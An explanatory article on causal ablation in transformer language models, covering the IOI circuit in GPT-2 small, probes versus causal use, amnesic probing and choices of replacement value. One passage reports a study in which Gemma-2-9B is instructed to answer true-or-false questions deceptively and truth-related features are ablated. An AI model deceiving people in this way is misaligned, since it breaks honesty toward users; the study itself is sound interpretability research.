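# Causal ablation of circuits in transformer language models

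## What is a circuit in a language model, and what does it mean to switch one off?

Causal ablation is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its output. A researcher who suspects that one part of the network causes a certain behaviour switches that part off while the network runs and measures the effect on the behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the internal steps between a model's input and its output. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in almost all current language models.

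Anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate every step the model takes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Causal Abstraction*, but add that such low-level facts bring no understanding, because no human can see the principle in billions of multiplications. Researchers therefore look for a coarser description of the model, and they need a way to check that it is accurate.

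### From tokens to scores

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the first term in the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer removes it.

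Attention heads and MLP blocks add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. An activation is any number or vector that a part of the network computes on a given input.

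After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The additions matter for everything that follows. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the final scores split into separate contributions:

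logits = (token's own vector × W) + (sum over heads of head output × W) + (sum over MLP blocks of MLP output × W)

where W is the final matrix. Each component, meaning each attention head or whole MLP block, has its own line in the account. The split is not quite exact. Transformers rescale the stream before the final multiplication, and the scale depends on all the contributions together. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found that altering one component usually moves the scale very little, but they warn that this can fail for large contributors in the last few layers.

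### The model as a graph

Every component reads a sum that contains the output of every earlier component, so you can draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. Each edge corresponds to one term in the sum that the later component reads. The architecture has no separate connection for each edge, but a researcher can intervene on one edge by replacing its term and leaving the others unchanged.

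A circuit is a small subgraph of this graph that is responsible for one behaviour. This definition closely follows *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Calling a subgraph "responsible" requires showing that the model uses it to produce the behaviour, which is harder than drawing the subgraph.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has become the standard example. OpenAI released this model in 2019. It has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit's task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of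 the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that is left. The main heads in the circuit line up with these steps:

- **Duplicate token heads** operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) operate at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from both occurrences of that name.
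- **Name mover heads** also operate at the last token. They attend to the names in the sentence, mostly to "Mary" now that the signal has lowered the weight on "John", and copy what they attend to into the output.

The three name mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including a few that make the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that these few heads guard against confident mistakes.

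GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task because the answer is a single token and the prompts are easy to vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the cases the model gets wrong, and reports 79.7% accuracy. The earlier 99.3% came from a different set of prompts and measured only how often the model scored the correct name above the other one.

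### Overwriting one value

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation gives a clear way to define switching off a name mover head. The theory treats a system as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operator do(x) as deleting the function for a variable X, putting a constant x in its place and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. An ablation does this to an activation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write M(x | do(a = v)) for a model M that runs on input x with activation a overwritten by the value v.

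To switch off head 9.9 at the word "to", a researcher runs the model on the Mary and John prompt and replaces the head's output vector at that word with another vector, v. Layers 0 to 8 run as usual, and so do the other heads in layer 9, because they work in parallel with head 9.9. The model then computes everything after that point, from the MLP block in layer 9 through layers 10 and 11 to the logits, with v in the sum where the head's vector would have been. The vector v can be all zeros, an average or an activation from another prompt, as long as it no longer carries the head's normal information about this input.

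The change in the logits is then the *total* effect of the head, which includes both its direct contribution to the scores and its indirect contribution through the input of later components. A head can have a large total effect even when its direct effect is small. In Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Lieberum and colleagues found a head in layer 24 with a large total effect on multiple-choice answers, nearly all of it through other heads in later layers.

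Ablation changes no weights, so the model runs as usual on the next prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, which typically changes many weights at once. If a behaviour disappears afterwards, researchers can't tell from that alone which pathway carried it. A permanent weight edit is more like ablation. If someone sets the output matrix of head 9.9 to zero, the model computes the same numbers as it would with zeros in place of the head's output. But the edit applies to every prompt and every position until someone reverses it, whereas an ablation can be limited to one token of one sentence.

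An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and compare the results directly, whereas a doctor cannot observe how the same patient would have fared on a different drug. Geiger and colleagues make a similar comparison with weather, brains and economies, where no one can measure and set the smallest variables with perfect precision.

### Measuring what changed

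The usual measure on a task like IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 17 and "John" a logit of 14. The difference is 3, and because softmax exponentiates logits, "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". If an ablation changes the logits to 15 and 14.5, the difference falls to 0.5 and the probability ratio to about 1.6. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI prompts, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35.

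The logit difference compares only two tokens. If an ablation lowered the logits of both names by 5, the difference would stay at 3, though the model might now continue with "the". This change would show up in the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

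For whole texts, researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an ablation cuts the last probability from 1/8 to 1/64, the perplexity doubles to 8, because one badly predicted token can raise the average loss a lot.

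### Necessary and sufficient

A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating the circuit makes the behaviour fail, and *sufficient* if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit is ablated. These are separate tests, and a circuit can pass either one and fail the other.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two separate paths doing the same job, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. The first path is not necessary, because the second still produces the answer when the first is ablated. It is sufficient, because the answer is still right when everything except the first path is ablated. Suppose instead that the model needs both paths, one to find the names in the sentence and the other to find which name is repeated. The first path is then necessary, because ablating it destroys the behaviour, but it is not sufficient, because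 keeping only that path also destroys the behaviour.

Real circuits show the same split. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside their circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its normal value of 3.56. The circuit thus recovered 87% of the model's performance, which is good evidence that its heads are sufficient when the MLP blocks are working. Wang and colleagues left those blocks running in this test, and when they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all.

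Sufficiency also doesn't identify a unique circuit. A smaller version, without the heads that make the right name less likely and certain backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit did.

The three name mover heads write the answer in an ordinary run, but they are not necessary for producing it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

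### Where the method came from

The idea is much older than language models. Neuroscientists have long studied what a brain region does by observing what an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged or removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) presents its experiments as a continuation of this research on fruit flies, vertebrates and humans. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) also compare ablation to other methods, including gene knockouts and drugs that target a single receptor. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

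An early use of ablation in transformers was pruning, partly to save computation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a trained translation model and replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that processes the source sentence made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing half of those 8 improved it. But when they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality held until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply.

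Pruning shows which heads a model can do without, but not what the others carry. To study that, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation analysis, a technique from statistics. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin, and mediation analysis separates the two effects. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The researchers then ran the nurse sentence with chosen neurons set to their values from the man sentence, and measured how much the pronoun probabilities changed. In a related test on GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 attention heads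 had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

Wang and colleagues built on this work to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits, one group of heads at a time. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues applied the same kind of intervention to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger. In Chinchilla, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the score of the correct answer.

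## Why is correlation not enough, and what does an ablation have to show?

To choose what to ablate, researchers often run a model on many prompts, record its activations and look for parts whose activity correlates with the behaviour. This is easy because it involves no intervention, but the correlations can be misleading.

### Probes, shared activity and attention weights

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs it on thousands of sentences, saves the activation at each word, labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they score each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the property is *decodable*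 from the activation.

A property can be decodable from a model's activations without the model using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Even if the activation does encode the property, later layers may never use it.

Researchers also group units that are active on the same prompts, assuming that these units work together. But two heads can be active together because both depend on the same earlier signal, even if only one of them affects the answer.

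Attention weights can also mislead, although they seem more direct because they show which tokens a head takes information from. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why a model with 7 billion parameters often uses a word after being told not to. One explanation is that naming the word primes the model to produce it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but it did the same in 93% of the successes, so this pattern can't explain the failures.

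During training, a head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to its function. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated heads in partly trained models. In OLMo 1B, after 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token of a text barely did so, but ablating them already lowered accuracy far more than ablating random heads did. In Pythia 1B, after 1 billion tokens, another group of heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but ablating them did no harm.

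### How a variable can be decodable and unused

Suppose an early layer computes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and writes the result into two coordinates of the residual stream. Later layers use the first coordinate to choose between "is" and "are", but nothing in the model uses the second.

```
                     ┌──> coordinate 1 ──> later layers ──> "is" or "are"
text ──> number ─────┤
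                     └──> coordinate 2 ──> (probe)
```

Coordinates 1 and 2 are equal on every prompt, so recording their values can't show which one the model uses. A probe trained on coordinate 2 is perfectly accurate, and coordinate 2 correlates perfectly with the verb because both depend on the subject's number, but coordinate 2 has no effect on the verb. To find out which coordinate the model uses, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. Setting coordinate 2 to zero changes nothing, whereas setting coordinate 1 to zero keeps the later layers from receiving the subject's number.

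Real models show similar gaps. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from a set of candidates. When it chose wrong, a probe on the last layer could still decode the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the information had reached the end of the network without determining the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could decode a concept's broader category in all four models studied. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found this way only weakly controlled which words the model predicted.

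### Deleting what a probe finds

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the model's activations. If the model uses the property, the deletion should make it worse at its task. Elazar and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a Google transformer that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

To delete a single direction from an activation h, you subtract the part of h that lies along it:

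h′ = h − (h · w) w

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1. One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, deleted its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common class.

Deleting hundreds of directions could damage any model, whatever those directions encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer, to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

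BERT could see the word that it had to predict in the main test, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common class) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
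| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes easily detected the starts and ends of phrases, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much deleting the property hurt word prediction.

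BERT may still use phrase boundaries early on, even if it no longer needs them at the end. The researchers made these deletions after the last layer. When they hid the target word and deleted the same information in the middle layers, prediction got somewhat worse.

The top row of the table has a different weakness, which is that random deletion was almost as destructive as deleting grammatical relations. The targeted deletion removed up to 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties they tested. They then tried a method that deletes only one direction per class, computed from the difference between the average activation of that class and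 the average of the others. Deleting the 41 directions this method found for grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random directions. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but most of the original 87-point drop probably came from the loss of other information.

### Brackets: depth, distance and the top of the stack

In ordinary language, nobody knows for certain which variables a model ought to use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. After "([", the only valid closing bracket is "]". The depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets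 in the tree of nested pairs also describe the nesting.

The models had two layers with one attention head each, and they were right 98.2% to 100% of the time on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. All three variables could be decoded to some degree. Predictions from linear probes correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and with the true distance at 0.35. The top of the stack was visible in the attention weights. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head put at least 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3% if it had attended equally to every position.

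The interventions separated the three variables. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second head's attention to the matching bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random position instead cost 1.4 points. Deleting the directions for depth cost nothing in the harder versions of the task. For distance, they deleted subspaces of increasing size and compared each with random subspaces of the same size:

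| Dimensions deleted (of 64) | Fall in accuracy, distance subspace | Fall in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing a random subspace can hurt this model, even if the subspace has only two dimensions. The small numbers in the middle column are therefore informative, because accuracy could have fallen.

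However, these directions do help the attention head attend to the matching bracket. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the probe's directions from the queries and keys instead of from the residual stream, the attention on the matching bracket dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. Where the edit was made may explain the difference, because the probes used the residual stream after the second layer, and the head has already run by then.

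An ablation can also leave the information it targets in place, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Jiang trained small networks to output the nesting depth itself, deleted the direction that a probe had found, and then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one. This is like deleting coordinate 1 in the diagram above while coordinate 2 still holds the number. In a transformer whose first layer encoded depth perfectly, accuracy on the task still fell by almost a third. The fall shows that later layers depended on the deleted copy of the information, but not whether the model could have done the task without the information, because it was still present elsewhere. When Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same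 size reduced it by less than 3%.

Jiang's result shows that anyone who deletes a probe's direction should train a second probe before drawing a conclusion. It does not overturn the bracket study, because depth was the required answer in Jiang's task and the network therefore had to represent it.

The same gap appears in a much larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. These directions, called features, often have a readable meaning. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of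 both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, where the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1%.

### Heads that are active together

In the main experiment, Xu tested whether shared activity can identify a circuit. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a single token, and then grouped heads whose concentration rose and fell together. Each group was only a candidate circuit, so Xu ablated it and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

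In the two ordinary transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, all four proposed groups passed, one of them weakly. The clearest case was a group of 10 heads in the first two layers of OLMo. Ablating it on natural text raised the loss by 1.44 and cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating the random sets slightly lowered the loss. In Pythia, ablating a group of 9 heads raised the loss by only 0.05, which alone would have made the group look almost irrelevant, but the logit of the correct token fell by 3 and accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%.

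The fifth group failed. It came from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Grouping heads over all the natural-text prompts found no structure. Xu then sorted the prompts by which blocks they used and found a group of 22 heads within one class of prompts. This grouping was 3 standard deviations better than random divisions of the prompts gave. But ablating these heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on that class of prompts and by 1.25 on the rest, several times more than ablating random sets of heads did. The heads were making the predictions worse on average, so they can't be a circuit that produces correct ones.

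Five random sets per test is a small number, and some of Xu's very large significance scores come from random sets that happened to behave almost alike. One of the passes is also poor evidence about how OLMo continues repeated sequences, because the model did this correctly only 1% of the time before any ablation.

### Features chosen by attribution and by correlation

Researchers can also use a correlation to choose what to remove from a model. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. They had the model assign a race or gender to first names and to professions, and they treated the association as real for names and as a stereotype for professions. They also had it assign an education level to each profession.

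They chose the top 100 features in each layer in two ways. For correlation, they picked features whose activation correlated with a demographic label. For attribution, they used gradients to estimate how much the probability of the model's answer would fall if a feature were set to zero, which approximates an ablation without running one. They then set the chosen features to zero and measured bias as how far the model's answers diverged from an even split or, for education, from US labour statistics.

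| Features from | Chosen by | Accuracy on names | Change in profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and names | attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race and names | correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | +23.6% |
| Race and professions | attribution | 94.9% → 94.3% | −23.1% |
| Race and professions | correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender and names | attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender and names | correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | −4.4% |
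| Education and professions | attribution | not measured | +75.5% |
| Education and professions | correlation | not measured | −30.7% |

For race, ablating the features chosen by attribution reduced the bias and left recognition nearly intact, while ablating those chosen by correlation made the bias worse and in one case lowered recognition by 14 points. The two methods differed little for gender, and correlation worked better for education. Without the features chosen by attribution, the model answered "Bachelor" for professions, such as teacher, that had previously received a range of education levels. A feature can have a large effect on the model's answer without being the source of its bias, so even features selected by their estimated causal effect need to be tested on the behaviour in question.

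Ablating the features chosen by attribution also damaged the output more, raising perplexity by 30.0% on average, compared with 4.1% for those chosen by correlation. The outputs were lists of words and labels, so these figures mostly reflect untidy formatting, and the averages hide large differences. Ablating the race and name features raised perplexity by 3.4% and reduced racial bias the most. Ablating the gender and profession features raised perplexity by 70.5% and reduced bias by 3.5%. When the prompt asked for the label before the word, ablating the attribution features instead lowered perplexity by 11.1%, and ablating the correlation features hardly changed it.

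### What makes an ablation convincing

An ablation can go wrong too, starting with the code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each head in this model produces 64 numbers per position. The software strings the numbers from all 12 heads in a layer into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Each number in the result is therefore a sum over all the heads:

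output_j = Σ_h Σ_i z_(h,i) × W_(h,i),j

where z_(h,i) is the i-th number from head h. To ablate a head, you set its 64 numbers to zero *before* the multiplication. The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers *after* it, which deletes a slice of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and none of the five most important heads in one version were in the other's top five. The faulty version ran without an error and produced a ranking, so only a direct check that the edit changes the intended numbers, and no others, would catch the mistake.

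The measure must also be able to change when a head is ablated. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Anyone who used accuracy on the additions to check that an ablation spares other abilities would find 0% before and after, and every head would seem harmless. When accuracy is near 100%, ablating a head can change the model's confidence considerably without changing its top prediction. Huang therefore used the log probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition and could rise or fall in both cases.

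Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them again on 100 others. New prompts matter because some of the top five of 144 heads will have ranked there partly by chance. Chance played little part here, since the heads ranked almost identically on the two sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974). On the new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

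To tell whether 0.412 is a large effect, we have to compare it with the effect of ablating other heads. In 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average effect was 0.029. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage might spread to all later layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. Their average effect was 0.051. No draw in either group reached 0.412.

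*ObserverBench* (2026) describes a stricter version of this procedure. It ranked 784 heads by attention to the relevant token, then ablated the top 32 one at a time on a separate set of prompts to choose eight. Each of the eight had a control head from the same layer with a similar output size, chosen without regard to its causal effect. On 256 new prompts, the eight heads had a much larger effect than their controls.

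Even with these precautions, Huang could not show that the five heads were specific to copying. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 more than it hurt addition, but 7.8% of random sets would show a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and the share of random sets matching or exceeding it rose to 27.4%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed the same test. Specificity needs its own evidence, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures it separately from necessity for whole circuits.

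### Reading null and positive results

An ablation that changes nothing shows only that this edit, at this point in the network, did not affect this measure on these prompts. To conclude that the model does not use some information, a researcher must also show that the edit removed the information, which a newly trained probe can check, and that the measure would have registered damage, as it did for the random subspaces in the bracket study. Even then, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns that a negative result alone is not evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components may carry the same information. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads took over from the name movers.

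If ablating a component does clearly more damage on new prompts than matched controls do, the component affects the behaviour under that edit, but we still don't know what it contributes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a case where almost all the evidence seemed to support one answer. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on problems that add or subtract clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Probes could decode the kind of problem from these heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

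Quirke tested whether this head signals to later layers which operation to perform. Copying its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21, as that hypothesis predicts. But when the activation came from a problem with the same operation as the one it was copied into, the log-probability of the source problem's answer rose by 1.34. The head was carrying general context from the prompt, and the experiment gave no sign of a separate signal for addition.

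## What should replace the activity that is removed?

A component always adds some vector to the residual stream, so a researcher who removes an activation has to replace it with another value. The choice of value can change the measured effect of an ablation severalfold, and researchers still disagree about which is best.

Let a(x) be the activation on the prompt x, and v the value that replaces it. Six replacements are in common use:

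| Method | Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | v = 0 | everything the activation carries | nothing |
| Mean | v = E[a(X′)] | differences between prompts | what the prompts have in common |
| Gaussian noise | v = a(x + ε), with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | part of the information in the noised tokens | the other tokens, and traces of the noised ones |
| Resampling | v = a(X′) | the information about x | what the prompts have in common, with the details of X′ added |
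| Counterfactual | v = a(π(x)) | the detail that differs between x and π(x) | everything that x and π(x) share |
| Optimal | v = a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | differences between prompts | whatever the best constant conveys |

X′ is a prompt drawn at random, independently of x, E is the average over such prompts, and π(x) is a counterfactual input for x. For Gaussian noise, researchers add random numbers to the embeddings of certain tokens and let the model compute the activation from the noisy embeddings.

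### Zero and the mean

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x) and keeps μ, which can contain useful information. For example, the correct next word in every IOI prompt is a name, so a head's average output over IOI prompts may encode that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves this information and removes only what differs between IOI prompts. Miller and colleagues consider this an advantage because it separates a narrow task from general abilities such as grammar.

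Zero ablation is the easiest method to run because it needs no other prompts and is the same for every task. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a head's average output is far from zero, later layers learned to work with inputs that include that average, and zeroing the head shifts their inputs away from what they learned to handle.

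Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero at each training step. For these networks, zero is a natural signal that a component is missing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

The mean avoids the shift, though *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls it only "slightly more principled" than zero. The mean can be a value that the activation never takes. If an activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, which later layers may never have received. The mean can also leak information. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position, and if only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean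 there is that prompt's own activation. They therefore pool the late positions.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tried a third constant, the value that an activation takes most often. They replaced a random half of the individual activations that attention heads compute before the output projection. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, the order reversed when they replaced 90% of the activations. Accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the most common value. Most of the activations are distributed around zero, which may explain why the constants usually gave similar results.

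### Activations from other prompts

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls resampling probably the most principled method, because every replacement is an activation that the model actually produces. In mean ablation, a researcher runs the model once with the average of many activations, whereas in resampling they run it with many different activations and average the effects. Resampling takes more computation, and a single replacement gives a noisy measurement. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts for each prompt they tested.

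A random prompt can also be a bad match. It may have a verb where the original prompt has a name, so the borrowed activation doesn't fit its new context. Li and Janson found that resampling caused a fairly low loss on a task whose prompts all share one template ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year). The loss was much higher on IOI, whose templates differ at nearly every position. When Pochinkov and colleagues borrowed activations from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, Mistral's accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%, far below its accuracy with any constant replacement.

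Taking replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt that closely matches the original lets the researcher choose what information to remove. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the kind of question. Activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark. Zeroing a component would damage the answer if the component carried the landmark, the language or the kind of question, and the researcher could not tell which.

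The IOI task allows the same control. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the first of the two names listed. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", the second name listed. If the researcher also swaps the two names at the start, the right answer is still "John", but it is now listed first, as "Mary" was in the original. A component that matters in the first comparison but not in the second probably tracks the name's position rather than the name itself.

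A counterfactual experiment can only find components that respond to the chosen difference between the original and counterfactual prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. They therefore fixed one set of counterfactual prompts for everyone who uses the benchmark.

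Many behaviours have no good counterfactual. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so an activation copied from the same position in the other prompt comes from the wrong word. They see the same difficulty in studying sentence order or the handling of misspelled words.

Gaussian noise needs no second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with swapping in another name on the IOI task in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, then restored the normal activation of one head at a time to see which heads recovered the correct answer. The two methods identified different heads. Under noise, one duplicate token head, 0.10, appeared to harm performance, although it normally helps.

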